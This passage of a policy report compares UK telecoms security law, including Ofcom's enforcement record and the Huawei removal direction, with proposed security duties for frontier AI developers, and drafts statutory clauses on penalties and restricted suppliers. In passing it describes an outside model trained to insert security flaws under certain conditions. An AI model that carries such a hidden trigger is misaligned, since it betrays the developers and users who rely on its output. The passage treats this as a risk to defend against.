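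Developers would not know that the simulated thefts proposed earlier were drills, so the regulator could also use them to see whether developers that noticed a theft reported it.

Sometimes an outsider will know about a breach before the developer does. For example, an intelligence agency might see the stolen file on the thief's computers. The NCSC should tell the developer as soon as it can do so without exposing its source.

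Cloud hosts also complicate reporting. In its draft, Ofcom says that a mobile brand must report an outage even if the fault lies in another company's network, and it accepts that it will receive some duplicate reports. An AI law should likewise require both the host and the developer to report, so that neither can assume the other has done so.

Reporting also carries a risk for the company. Ofcom opened an investigation into the internet telephone company Vonage after receiving a report under section 105K, and the case ended in a penalty over emergency calls. A developer's lawyers will know of such cases when they decide whether a suspicion is "reasonable". Concealing a theft must therefore have worse consequences for a developer than reporting it.

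### Who else should know

Section 105J requires telecoms providers to warn users because users are the people an intrusion is likely to harm. A stolen AI model mostly threatens people and organisations that have never dealt with its developer, such as a hospital whose software attackers could use the model to break into, so applying the same rule to AI developers would send the warning to the wrong people. The technical agency should instead warn the likely targets. It could tell them what attackers may now be able to do and which systems to repair first, without naming the developer.

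Other developers need to know about a breach quickly, since a spy who has got into one laboratory has probably tried the rest. Most Tier 1 telecoms companies already share what they learn from incidents through an industry group or an NCSC platform. AI developers could share technical details in the same way, such as the attacker's methods and internet addresses, though the industry is so small that the others would often guess who the victim was.

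Section 105L would also need a new list of foreign recipients. It allows Ofcom to inform an "overseas regulator", defined as a body with functions corresponding to Ofcom's own. A copy of that definition would probably exclude CAISI, which tests AI models but does not regulate their developers. The AI version should also name security agencies and AI institutes. An American developer will normally tell its own government first, and that government may object to a detailed British report. If it does, the first notice could be limited to which model is affected, when the compromise happened and whether it is continuing.

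Whether and when to tell the public is the hardest decision. An announcement would alert the thief that the theft had been discovered, and might advertise the stolen model to buyers. But if officials say nothing, organisations that have not been told privately cannot prepare, and a regulator whose supervision had failed would have a reason to stay silent for as long as possible. A fair rule would keep a confirmed theft confidential for 30 days, with 30-day extensions only if the Secretary of State certifies that national security requires them. The minister should have to report each extension to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already hears secret evidence.

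## Penalties, appeals and private claims

Ofcom can fine a telecoms provider that it finds has broken its security duties, and order it to remedy the breach. In urgent cases it can order temporary steps before it finishes investigating. People who lose money because of the breach may also be able to sue. In more than four years, Ofcom appears to have fined only one company under the Act, for an outage that involved no attacker.

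### Fines

Section 105S extends the penalty system Ofcom already used for its other telecoms rules to cover security. Ofcom first notifies the company of the suspected breach, the steps it should take and any fine Ofcom proposes. After the company replies, Ofcom either drops the matter or issues a "confirmation decision", which can impose the fine and set deadlines for fixing the breach.

| Breach | Largest single fine | Largest daily fine if the breach continues |
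| --- | --- | --- |
| Most security duties | 10% of the turnover of the company's "relevant business" | £100,000 |
| Failing to explain a departure from the Code | £10 million | £50,000 |

Daily fines start only once a company has missed the deadline for action set in a confirmation decision. A company that left a weakness open for a year before the decision would owe no daily fines for that year. The Secretary of State can change the fixed sums with the approval of both Houses, but cannot change the 10% limit.

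Section 97 of the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) defines the relevant business mainly as providing communications networks, services and related facilities. Turnover is measured over the year ending on the 31 March before Ofcom's notification. Ministers set the accounting rules in the *Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Penalties) (Rules for Calculation of Turnover) Order* (2003). Under these rules, a company deducts VAT and rebates and ignores trade between its own businesses.

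Neither text limits the calculation to UK sales. The Code applies a UK test only to sort companies into tiers. The lack of a limit rarely matters for an operator that earns nearly all its money in Britain, but it would matter greatly for an American AI developer. A court might still limit the calculation to UK sales, since British courts presume that laws apply only within the country. If Parliament wants an AI law to count worldwide sales, it should state that in the law.

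### Interim steps

Sections 105U and 105V let Ofcom act before it has finished a case. Ofcom needs reasonable grounds to believe that a provider has broken its duty to prevent or respond to security compromises, and that the breach has caused a compromise or created an imminent risk of one. It must also judge the matter serious enough to justify acting early. The provider gets a chance to object, but the Act sets no minimum period for this. Ofcom can then direct the provider to take specific steps by specific dates, and must finish the main case as soon as reasonably practicable.

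Ofcom cannot fine a provider just for ignoring the direction, because Parliament left section 105V off the list of duties enforceable by fine. Ofcom would have to ask a court for an injunction. It had not used the power by September 2025.

The word "imminent" would cause problems if applied to AI developers. If a developer let 500 engineers copy its model weights without a second person's approval, that would be a serious weakness, but nobody could show that a theft was about to happen. The regulator would have to use the ordinary procedure, and a spy could exploit the weakness in the meantime.

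### Appeals

A company can appeal against most of Ofcom's security decisions to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The Tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, asking whether Ofcom acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. Older law derived from the EU also required it to take due account of the merits of the case. Section 13 of the Act removes that requirement for certain security decisions, including demands to explain a departure from the Code, assessment notices and interim directions. A company told to disconnect a system could argue that Ofcom had ignored important evidence, but not simply that another measure would have been better.

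Parliament left fines off that list, which is a sensible division to copy. A tribunal that reopened every technical judgement could delay an order until it was useless. A fine can wait, and a company facing one of perhaps £2 billion should be able to challenge the reasons for it more fully.

An appeal normally suspends an assessment notice. If Ofcom has marked the notice urgent, an appeal within 14 days still suspends duties such as admitting inspectors or showing them documents, but the company must carry on with any tests and interviews. Section 105V contains no rule suspending interim directions. An AI law should state that orders protecting model weights stay in force during an appeal unless the Tribunal suspends them.

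### Private claims

Under section 105W, providers owe their main security duties to "every person who may be affected" by a breach. Anyone who suffers loss because of a breach can sue if Ofcom consents, and Ofcom can attach conditions to its consent. A provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. A victim can also sue anyone who induced the breach in order to harm them. Nobody can sue over a provider's failure to report to Ofcom, because section 105W does not cover the reporting duty in section 105K.

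It is hard to know whether anyone has tried to bring a private claim, because the powers that the Act requires Ofcom to cover in its yearly security reports do not include its power to consent to such claims.

In AI, the words "every person who may be affected" would be valuable because they cover more than customers. A hospital that had never dealt with a developer could sue after criminals used the developer's stolen model against it. But the hospital would have to prove that the attackers used that model and that the developer's poor security had allowed the theft. An attack using a stolen model may look much like one using a model that anybody can download.

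The rule that private claims need the regulator's consent protects a developer from thousands of weak claims after a publicised theft. It also gives the regulator a conflict of interest, since a trial might show that its own supervision had failed. The regulator should have to give reasons for refusing consent, and the court should be able to overrule it.

### What Ofcom has punished

BT, which connects the UK's 999 calls, had a fault in its emergency call system on 25 June 2023. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) traces it to a configuration error in a server file, which made call handlers' computers restart whenever a call arrived. After about an hour, staff tried to switch to the backup system but failed, because the instructions were poor and they did not know the process. The failed attempt turned a partial fault into a total one. When staff did get the backup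 working, it could not handle the demand. Nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed over ten and a half hours.

Ofcom opened an investigation three days later and reached its decision on 22 July 2024, almost 13 months after the outage. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023), BT had broken section 105A(1)(c), the duty to prepare for a compromise, and regulation 9, which covers backups and recovery. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, reduced by 30% from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled. The emergency services had confirmed no cases of serious harm.

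Ofcom fined BT for being unprepared. The configuration error would not have been a breach if BT had taken appropriate measures. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could fine a developer that had never rehearsed its response to a theft.

Ofcom used no enforcement powers under the Act between October 2024 and September 2025. It fined two companies over emergency calls that year, but under older rules called the General Conditions. Vonage paid £700,000 for failing to keep emergency calls available, and Gigaclear £122,500 for failings in the caller locations it gave to emergency services. Ofcom had also investigated Vonage under the Act, including its duty to report, but dropped that part to concentrate on the most serious concern.

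Ofcom has since become more active. In December 2025 it opened two cases under the Act, both about outages. Ofcom's *Investigation into Three following voice service outage on 25 June 2025* (2025) concerns a failure that also stopped some customers reaching the emergency services, and its *Investigation into BT following voice service interconnect outages* (2025) concerns two days of problems on BT's EE mobile network. Both cases were still open in the summer of 2026. In August 2026, Ofcom began investigating how two companies had answered security questions it had sent them in June 2025, almost 14 months earlier, as set out in its *Investigation into Zayo Group UK Limited* (2026) and *Investigation into Tata Communications (UK) Limited* (2026).

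Ofcom opened the case most relevant to AI on 27 November 2026. Daisy Communications, which trades as O2 Business, could not produce the written security risk assessments for 2024 or 2025 that the Regulations require. Ofcom had demanded them on 19 June, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom opens security probe into Daisy's O2 Business risk assessments* (2026). Jackson's *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments* (2026) quotes Ofcom's notice, in which the regulator says it found the problem during routine monitoring and has not reached a conclusion. Ofcom has not alleged that Daisy suffered a cyberattack.

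Ofcom's investigation of Daisy appears to be the first under the Act's security duties that did not start with an outage. Ofcom told the industry in an open letter that many other providers had scattered their risk information across several documents, and that some assessments neglected new threats and suppliers. If Ofcom fines Daisy, an AI regulator will have a useful precedent for punishing a missing risk assessment before anything has gone wrong.

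No sanction appears to have followed a cyber intrusion, though Ofcom has had at least one opportunity to consider one. When it analysed the cyber incidents reported in the regime's first two years, it found that some providers had been slow to install software updates and that attackers had exploited the flaws. It decided to engage further with those providers if the problem recurred.

That was consistent with Ofcom's *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*, in which Ofcom planned to work with companies over the first few years and expected cooperation to reduce the number of breaches. Most of the Code's deadlines had also not yet passed. But telecoms therefore offers no evidence about how a regulator would prove a security failure that let a spy in, or how it would set the penalty.

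### Fining an invented AI developer

If an AI law capped fines at 10% of sales, a developer with worldwide sales of £20 billion, including £1 billion in the UK, would face a maximum fine of £2 billion if the law counted worldwide sales, or £100 million if it counted only UK sales. Daily fines of £100,000 would add £36.5 million over a year in either case. The developer would make £100,000 in worldwide sales in less than three minutes.

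The earlier example of a security measure helps show whether such fines would change the developer's behaviour. The measure cost £40 million a year and reduced the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer £1 billion and everyone else £9 billion. These figures are invented, and the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

The measure saves the developer an average of £20 million a year in its own losses, so the developer needs another £20 million a year in benefit to justify buying it. If the developer refuses, it breaches its duty and has a 3% chance each year of a theft followed by a fine. If it buys the measure, it complies and owes nothing even if a thief succeeds.

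| Fine after a theft | Amount | Share of the £10 billion loss | Average yearly cost of refusing the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of worldwide sales | £2 billion | 20% | £60 million |
| 10% of UK sales | £100 million | 1% | £3 million |
| The same share of sales as BT's fine | About £17 million | 0.2% | £0.5 million |

The last row assumes that BT's group revenue was about £21 billion a year, which makes its fine less than 0.1% of revenue. Only the worldwide maximum would persuade the developer, and only if the regulator discovers and fully punishes at least one theft in three. Regulators rarely impose the maximum. Mobile News' *Ofcom clobbers Virgin Media O2 with record £28m fine over cancellation failings* reports a larger fine than BT's, for making it hard to cancel a contract.

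Fines after a theft are therefore a weak deterrent unless they are very large, but a very large fine takes money from a company that needs to spend more on security. BT's fine went to the Treasury, so a fine would not compensate the hospitals either.

Daily fines work better in this example. Once they started, they would cost the developer £36.5 million a year, more than the £20 million needed to make it adopt the measure. But if the measure cost £60 million instead of £40 million, the developer would save money by paying the fines, even though the measure would still save society £200 million a year. The EU's Digital Markets Act caps daily penalties at 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, which for this developer would come to £1 billion over a year.

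A maximum fine set as a percentage of revenue also fails for companies that sell nothing. Birchwood, the invented start-up with £2 billion from investors and no sales, would face a maximum fine of zero. The Online Safety Act avoids this by setting the maximum at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An AI law needs a higher fixed amount, because £18 million is less than 1% of what Birchwood has raised.

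### Fines and the incentive to report

Suppose the regulator would fine our developer the full £2 billion if the developer reported a theft that its own poor security had allowed. If it hid the theft and was found out, it could face a second £2 billion fine for failing to report, because the Act's 10% cap also applies to breaches of section 105K. On those figures, hiding the theft leads to a lower expected fine whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. The chance may well be lower than that, because copying a file leaves the original on the developer's computers.

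Halving the fine for a developer that reports on time would lower the figure to 25%. The fine would still be £1 billion, an average of £30 million a year for a developer that refused the measure, which is more than the £20 million needed to persuade it to adopt the measure. Full immunity would encourage more reports but remove the fine's effect on security.

Ofcom took account of BT's report and cooperation, but BT could hardly have hidden a failure of the 999 service. An AI law should put the discount for reporting and cooperation in the statute, so that a developer's lawyers can rely on it during an incident. It should also make deliberate concealment a criminal offence for the managers responsible, who may fear prosecution more than a fine that shareholders pay.

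### Orders before a theft

In a confirmation decision, Ofcom can already order a telecoms company to fix a weakness that nobody has exploited. But the process is slow, as the BT case showed. The assessment clause proposed earlier would let an AI regulator act at once when model weights are at immediate risk. It would not cover the 500 engineers, whose access is a constant danger but not an emergency.

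The regulator should be able to order a specific improvement within weeks, without first deciding whether to fine anybody. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator could stop it from starting a new training run or moving weights to the site with the weakness. Delay matters a great deal to companies that replace their models every few months. A developer with £20 billion in annual sales earns about £55 million a day, so it would lose more in sales from a one-day interruption to its business than it would pay in a year of the Act's daily fines.

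That power could also do a lot of damage if the regulator got the facts wrong. An improvement order should not shut down a model that is already in service, because hospitals and banks may depend on it. The regulator should order a shutdown only while somebody is copying the weights.

> **Penalties and improvement orders**
>
> (1) The regulator may fine a developer that breaches a duty in this Act up to £100 million or 10% of its group's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
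>
> (2) The regulator may order a developer to take a security measure by a set date, even if no model compromise has occurred or is imminent.
>
> (3) If the developer misses that date, the regulator may fine it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Until the developer complies, the regulator may also forbid it to begin training a covered model or to move a covered model's weights to a specified place.
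>
> (4) The maximum fine for a breach that led to a model compromise is halved if the developer reported the compromise on time.
>
> (5) A manager who deliberately conceals a reportable compromise from the regulator commits an offence.
>
> (6) An order stays in force during an appeal unless the Tribunal suspends it. The Tribunal must consider the merits of an appeal against a fine.

Subsection (1) counts the whole group's sales, because a regulator would otherwise have to argue with Google about how much of its advertising income came from AI. The maximum fine could then be far too high for a group that size, so the regulator would also need the Act's rule that every fine must be proportionate to the breach. Subsection (3) would produce no daily fine for Birchwood, so the regulator would have to rely on the ban on new training. That may be enough, since a start-up with nothing to sell depends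 on its next model. If the weights are abroad, a British ban would be as hard to enforce as a British fine, unless the developer valued its UK business enough to obey.

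## Ordering a supplier's products out

An AI developer could meet all its own security duties and still buy from a supplier that a hostile government controls. Telecoms operators had this problem with Huawei, and Parliament responded by giving ministers, rather than Ofcom, the power to order a supplier's products out. Ministers appear to have used it only against Huawei.

### The notice and the direction

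To order a supplier's products out of telecoms networks, a minister must issue a designation notice naming the supplier and a designated vendor direction to the operators. Only the operators have to obey, so Huawei can still lawfully offer its equipment in Britain.

The Secretary of State can issue a notice only if they consider it necessary in the interests of national security. A direction must meet the same test, and the minister must also consider its requirements proportionate to their purpose. Because both tests depend on what the minister "considers", a judge would be slow to substitute a different view. Sections 105Z1 to 105Z29 contain no right of appeal against a notice or a direction, so a company that objected would have to seek judicial review. The sections also provide no compensation.

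In a direction under the Act, ministers can ban operators from using or installing a product, require them to remove, disable or modify it, or restrict only how they use it. A requirement can apply to a single function or part of a network, and it can cover equipment that an operator bought before the Act existed. The minister must allow a reasonable time for each step and review the direction from time to time.

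### What a minister may weigh, and what may stay secret

Section 105Z8 lists twelve matters that the minister may consider before designating a supplier. Some concern the product, including its quality and security, how reliably the supplier can deliver and maintain it, and how widely people use it in Britain and abroad. Others concern who makes the product, who owns or controls the supplier, where they are based, how their conduct has affected any country's national security, and how easily somebody could influence or compel them to act against British security.

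Ministers do not have to find that the supplier has done anything wrong. That is sensible, since they would probably get proof of a hidden function only after somebody had used it. But the Act's list of factors they may consider is open-ended and names no country. An American cloud company is also based abroad, and American law can also compel it to hand over data. It differs from Huawei because British ministers do not regard the American government as hostile, and the Act leaves that judgement to them.

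Normally the minister must consult the supplier and the operators, give reasons, send the supplier a copy of the direction, and lay the direction and the designation notice before Parliament. The minister may skip any of these steps that would, in the minister's view, harm national security, and can also forbid the companies to disclose what the documents contain. In an extreme case, a supplier could learn that it had been designated but not why, never see the direction and be forbidden to discuss any of it, and Parliament would not be told. Secrecy may sometimes be justified, for example if publishing an order would reveal how an intelligence agency had found the problem. But someone outside the government should see the order, and the Act does not provide for that.

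### Monitoring and penalties

To check whether an operator is obeying a direction, the minister can demand a compliance plan from the operator and information from anyone who appears to have it. If the minister has told Ofcom to monitor the operator, Ofcom can inspect the operator's premises after giving at least 28 days' notice.

| Breach | Largest single penalty | Largest daily penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
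| Disobeying a direction | 10% of relevant turnover | £100,000 |
| Failing to produce a compliance plan, obstructing an Ofcom inspection, breaking a secrecy requirement or withholding information | £10 million | £50,000 |

If a breach creates an immediate risk of a serious threat to national security, the minister can issue an urgent enforcement direction. The company must obey it at once, and the minister decides afterwards whether to confirm it.

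These powers came into force on the day the Act became law, but the penalty rules were incomplete. Hansard's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025) records the telecoms minister, Chris Bryant, telling MPs in March 2025 that no rules yet defined "turnover" for calculating penalties. By then, the operators had been under a direction for more than two years, and most of its deadlines had passed. Bryant's order supplied the definition. An AI law should have its penalty rules in place before its duties take effect.

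A month earlier, DSIT's *Designated Vendor Directions* (2025) had explained how officials would set fines. They grade each breach by its severity and how far the operator was to blame, which gives a starting point between 0.1% and 8% of turnover. For an operator with a relevant turnover of £5 billion, the starting point is at most £5 million for a minor, unavoidable breach and at most £400 million for a very serious, deliberate one. Officials then adjust the figure, and take off 20% if the operator admits the breach before formally responding to it.

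An operator is treated as less culpable if it broke a direction in order to prevent a major network failure. AI developers would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could be fined for keeping a banned product running for a week, even if that was safer than removing it immediately and switching off the alarms that protect its model weights.

### The Huawei direction

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, designated Huawei's British company and its affiliates on 13 October 2022. She sent directions to 35 companies the same day, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), making the policy of July 2020 legally binding. The recipients included BT and Vodafone, as well as the retailer Currys, the mast owner Cellnex and the British arms of China Telecom and China Mobile.

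The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* contains twelve requirements. The table lists the main ones and the deadlines ministers later set for Ofcom to report on five of them.

| In force from the end of | Main requirement | Ofcom's report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 October 2022 | No new Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what is there; Huawei may no longer run network equipment for an operator | None |
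| 28 January 2023 | No Huawei in mobile access networks serving sites significant to national security | None |
| 31 July 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of 5G access networks | 31 October 2023 |
| 31 October 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of full fibre and similar access networks | 31 January 2024 |
| 31 December 2023 | No Huawei in core network functions | 31 March 2024 |
| 31 December 2025 | No Huawei high-speed transmission equipment in core networks | 31 March 2026 |
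| 31 December 2027 | No Huawei in any part of a 5G network | 31 March 2028 |

The 5G cap requires an operator to keep Huawei to 35% of its sites in each size class, 35% of its yearly traffic and 35% of each other type of equipment. In the government's example, an operator that has upgraded 6,000 large sites and 1,000 small ones to 5G may use Huawei at up to 2,100 of the large sites and 350 of the small ones. It cannot use its allowance for small sites on more large ones. The traffic limit stops the operator from concentrating Huawei equipment at its busiest sites. If the network carries 10 petabytes a year, at most 3.5 may pass through Huawei equipment.

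Ministers chose 35% as a compromise. They thought a lower cap or an earlier date would endanger the networks, because there were few other suppliers and the pandemic had slowed the work.

Operators may still use some Huawei equipment, subject to conditions. They must first have it evaluated, normally through the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, where engineers examine the company's products under the NCSC's oversight. Huawei staff who connect to a network remotely must usually do so from within the UK, while the operator's staff watch in real time. The operator's staff must also accompany Huawei staff on site.

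Ministers extended two of the deadlines after consultation. The original deadline for removing Huawei from the core was January 2023. A few operators said they could not meet it without risking outages, so ministers moved it to the end of that year and gave them three more months to meet the fibre cap. The NCSC agreed that this was sensible.

### The deadline BT missed

BT did not finish in time, even with the extension. ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) reports that more than 99% of BT's core traffic had moved to other suppliers' equipment by early January 2024. The older 2G and 3G services made up the rest. BT said it had met the earlier limits on 5G sites and traffic.

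No penalty appears to have followed. Press reports mentioned fines of £100,000 a day, but these, like Ofcom's daily fines, can start only after a formal decision that the operator is in breach. In October 2024 Bryant told Parliament that two deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). Ministers were probably right to be lenient, because BT had removed most of the risk and a rushed change to the core could have cut off customers. But other operators would have learned from the case that they could miss a deadline in a direction without much consequence.

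Outsiders can find out very little about compliance. The UK government's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom to collect operators' own calculated percentages, with lists of the sites and equipment those figures are based on, and to report to the minister. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that when someone asked for a list of breaches by the four big mobile operators, Ofcom replied that it did not hold one, suggested asking DSIT, and warned that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

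The latest evidence on progress comes mostly from the companies. In March 2026 BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, said BT had removed Huawei equipment completely from its 5G radio network and largely from 4G (The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026)). BT seems likely to meet the 2027 deadline, at least for its masts. The UK government has said the country is on a path to complete removal by then, but it has not published figures for each operator.

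### What removal cost

When ministers announced the Huawei ban in 2020, they expected it to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to $2.5 billion (Fortune, 2020). Operators similarly estimated a cost of up to £2 billion. BT put its own share at £500 million (City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*), more than 150 times DSIT's highest estimate of one provider's initial costs from the 2026 changes to the Code.

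Replacing Huawei equipment affected customers. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports the view of Ben Poskaitis, of the connectivity company NetCov, that London's 5G has fallen behind that of other British cities while operators replace the equipment. This is weak evidence of how much harm the replacement did, because it is one specialist's analysis and London is a difficult place to run a mobile network for other reasons.

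Removing one supplier also left operators more dependent on the others. Ofcom warned in its second security report that Ericsson and Nokia dominate the equipment in British mobile cores, and that Ericsson has replaced Huawei as the leading supplier. A design fault, a shortage of spare parts or a financial crisis at either company could therefore affect several operators at once. Ofcom also listed the possibility that ministers might need to restrict one of these suppliers. If that supplier were Ericsson, operators would have very little choice.

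In a report published by the UK government, its Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council also found that removing high-risk suppliers had made the concentration worse, and was particularly worried about Ericsson's role in the core. According to the UK government's *Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification report Government response*, the council warned that suppliers who seem to compete may depend on the same component makers.

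### Security or sanctions?

Critics argue that Britain removed Huawei because Washington wanted it to. The direction's own reasons partly support them.

Ministers gave several reasons unrelated to American sanctions. Chinese law can compel a company to help the state, or compel its employees to do so, possibly without the company's knowledge. British overseers had found serious engineering faults in Huawei's products year after year. Huawei also had an estimated 44% share of full fibre access networks and 35% of mobile ones in 2019, so a fault or an attack could do a great deal of damage.

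But ministers knew most of this in January 2020, when they let Huawei stay, subject to a 35% cap. Later sanctions forced the company to use manufacturing tools that the NCSC had never examined. Two of the twelve requirements apply specifically to equipment that the American rule affected. Ministers also expected suitable spare parts to run out after 2027. The old security concerns therefore explain the caps, and the sanctions mostly explain the complete removal.

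The sanctions argument is still a security argument, since nobody can be sure that equipment made with unknown tools is secure. It also means an American decision largely determined which supplier British operators could use. American decisions would constrain an AI law even more, because most of the leading developers and chip designers are American.

A second criticism is that the government has never published proof of a hidden "back door" in Huawei equipment. The direction refers to a risk that somebody could insert one. That is a reasonable basis for acting, because a state might leave a back door unused until a crisis. The Salt Typhoon hackers, however, got in without one, through weaknesses that ordinary maintenance could have removed. Removing Huawei guards against sabotage by a supplier and dependence on it, but there is little public evidence that it has made ordinary espionage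 harder.

### An AI developer's suppliers

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought the Huawei case had lessons for other industries. Wiggin's *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee publishes report highlighting the risks* reports that the committee thought the government had acted too late to find new 5G suppliers, and wanted it to assess urgently how far Britain might depend on the suppliers of emerging technologies. The table gives estimates of how far a frontier AI developer might depend on its suppliers.

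| Supplier | How a hostile state could use it | Would a removal order help? | Is there a substitute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | A hidden function or a weakness in the processor or its built-in software | Only if a hostile state could control the designer or factory | Very few, and switching can take years |
| Cloud hosts | Access to the machines that hold the weights | Yes, if a hostile state controls the host | A few large ones; moving takes months |
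| Data labelling companies | Planting misleading training data, or learning what the developer is working on | Somewhat | Many |
| Contractors with access to systems | Recruiting or placing an insider | Little, because the same person can join another company | Many |
| Software | A malicious update, or a program that copies data out | Yes, if the maker is hostile; much less if hackers have got into a trusted maker | Usually, though some free components are hard to avoid |
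| Outside AI models | Hidden flaws in the code or training data that the model produces | Yes, at low cost | Yes, often the developer's own model |

Models made by other companies are the best case for a removal order. A developer's engineers might use a freely downloadable Chinese model to write code or create training examples. If they run it on their own machines, the model need not send anything to its maker, but the maker could have trained it to introduce security flaws in certain circumstances. The developer could replace it within days. The Act's wording would cover a free download, because it applies to goods and services a supplier has "made available" as well as those it has sold.

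Chips would be the hardest product to order out. Leading developers train mainly on processors designed by Nvidia or Google, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of both. A developer that replaced one with the other would still depend on the same factories, which is the kind of hidden concentration the advisory council found in telecoms. Telecoms operators needed seven years to replace Huawei's equipment, even though they could buy from Ericsson and Nokia. An order to stop using Nvidia's chips would probably halt a developer's work, so ministers could not credibly threaten to issue one.

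A cloud host falls in between. If a hostile government bought the host, an order to leave would clearly be justified. If the host were merely careless, the improvement order proposed earlier would be better, because moving the weights to another company would create new copies and give new staff access to them. The move might be riskier than staying for a month while the host fixed its systems.

Caps would also work badly for AI. A 35% cap makes sense when the danger is a large part of the country losing phone service at once. But suppose a developer runs its best model on 200 groups of computers, each with a full copy of the weights. A 35% cap would allow a suspect supplier's equipment in 70 of them, and a thief could steal the weights from any one. An unacceptable supplier therefore has to be barred from all equipment that can reach the weights.

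Another difficulty is that a trusted software supplier can become dangerous overnight. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. On the day the attack became public, the US cyber security agency ordered federal departments to disconnect the affected products. A British minister could also act quickly by skipping consultation, but would first have to designate SolarWinds as a national security risk, even though the company was the victim of the attack. A law for AI developers should allow temporary orders that apply to a product without judging its maker.

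### Stolen weights and bought equipment

A more basic limitation of the power to ban suppliers is that a spy can still get access to model weights by stealing a password, recruiting an engineer or exploiting a flaw in an ordinary program. With Huawei, ministers were worried about equipment that operators had bought and installed, so removing it removed the risk.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier fit this pattern, although nobody took weights in any of them. Banning a supplier's products would not have prevented the intrusion into OpenAI's messages, the alleged bugging of its conference room or the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models. An order against the contractors' employers would have ended that misuse, but Anthropic could have ended it in minutes by cancelling their key.

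Supplier attacks happen, and a state that failed to get in directly might try one. But no single legal power could deal with every kind of attack on RAND's list. There is therefore a modest case for a removal power in an AI law, though that power should not replace the duties on access, staff and monitoring.

The Huawei direction's rules for the equipment that stays would help most. Operators must evaluate it, watch remote sessions as they happen and escort the supplier's staff. An AI developer could apply all three rules to a chip maker's engineers or a cloud host's technicians without replacing any machines. The evaluation centre also shows that a supplier will sometimes open its products to government experts in return for access to a market. Britain would have less bargaining power with Nvidia than it had with Huawei, so an evaluation centre for AI hardware would probably have to be a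 joint project with the United States.

### When the AI developer is the supplier

A government can also decide that the AI developer is the risky supplier. In the best-known case, Anthropic refused early in 2026 to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with both the department and defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that the government was likely punishing the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while that case continued.

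The dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic would sell, whereas Huawei was designated because of what a foreign state might make it do. A government may reasonably refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but stopping other customers from using that supplier is a much stronger measure. If ministers can use a security power to do this because they dislike a supplier's terms, developers will have a reason to drop restrictions on dangerous uses, which could leave the public less safe.

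This might also be possible in Britain. One of the American laws at issue defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but section 105Z8 has no such limit and lets a minister consider how reliably a company supplies its products. A minister could argue that a developer which might withdraw its model from the armed forces is unreliable, and British courts usually defer to ministers on national security. At present the effect would be narrow, because a direction can bind only telecoms companies. It could stop BT from using a developer's model to run its network, but not a bank or a hospital from using the same model. For the government's own purchases, the Procurement Act 2023 already allows ministers to bar a supplier on national security grounds.

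A power written for AI should rule out this use in its text:

> **Restricted suppliers**
>
> (1) The Secretary of State may direct a developer, or a host that stores a covered model's weights, to stop or limit its use of a supplier's products, services or staff in any system that can reach the weights.
>
> (2) The Secretary of State may do so only if he or she considers the direction proportionate, and necessary to prevent a foreign state from using the supplier to copy, alter or disable a covered model.
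>
> (3) Before giving a direction, the Secretary of State must obtain the technical agency's written advice on whether a substitute exists, how long the change would take, and whether making it would put the weights at greater risk.
>
> (4) If an attacker has tampered with a product, the Secretary of State may order developers to disconnect it for up to 30 days. Subsection (3) does not apply, and the order implies nothing about the supplier's conduct.
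>
> (5) A supplier's refusal to sell and its conditions of sale are not grounds for a direction.
>
> (6) If the Secretary of State withholds a direction from Parliament, he or she must send it, with reasons, to the Intelligence and Security Committee within 14 days.

Subsection (3) reflects what happened in telecoms, where ministers had to extend deadlines after operators explained how long replacement would take. The agency's advice would not bind the minister, who might have to act against a supplier that nobody can easily replace. Subsection (5) would give a court something definite to test, though it would not stop a minister from disguising a commercial quarrel as a security concern.

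## Choosing the law that would carry the duties

A government that wanted to bind AI developers could ask Parliament for a statute covering them alone, as the UK government did for telecoms companies. It could use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill ("the Bill"), which was close to becoming law in late 2026, or include security duties in a wider AI safety bill. It could also rely on contracts and voluntary agreements, which need no legislation.

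### Whom the Bill covers

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of services such as electricity, water and health care to manage risks to their computer systems. At the Lords second reading, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister listed the main additions: data centres above a certain size, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized firms that run other organisations' IT. Regulators can also designate a "critical supplier" if a failure at that company could disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life.

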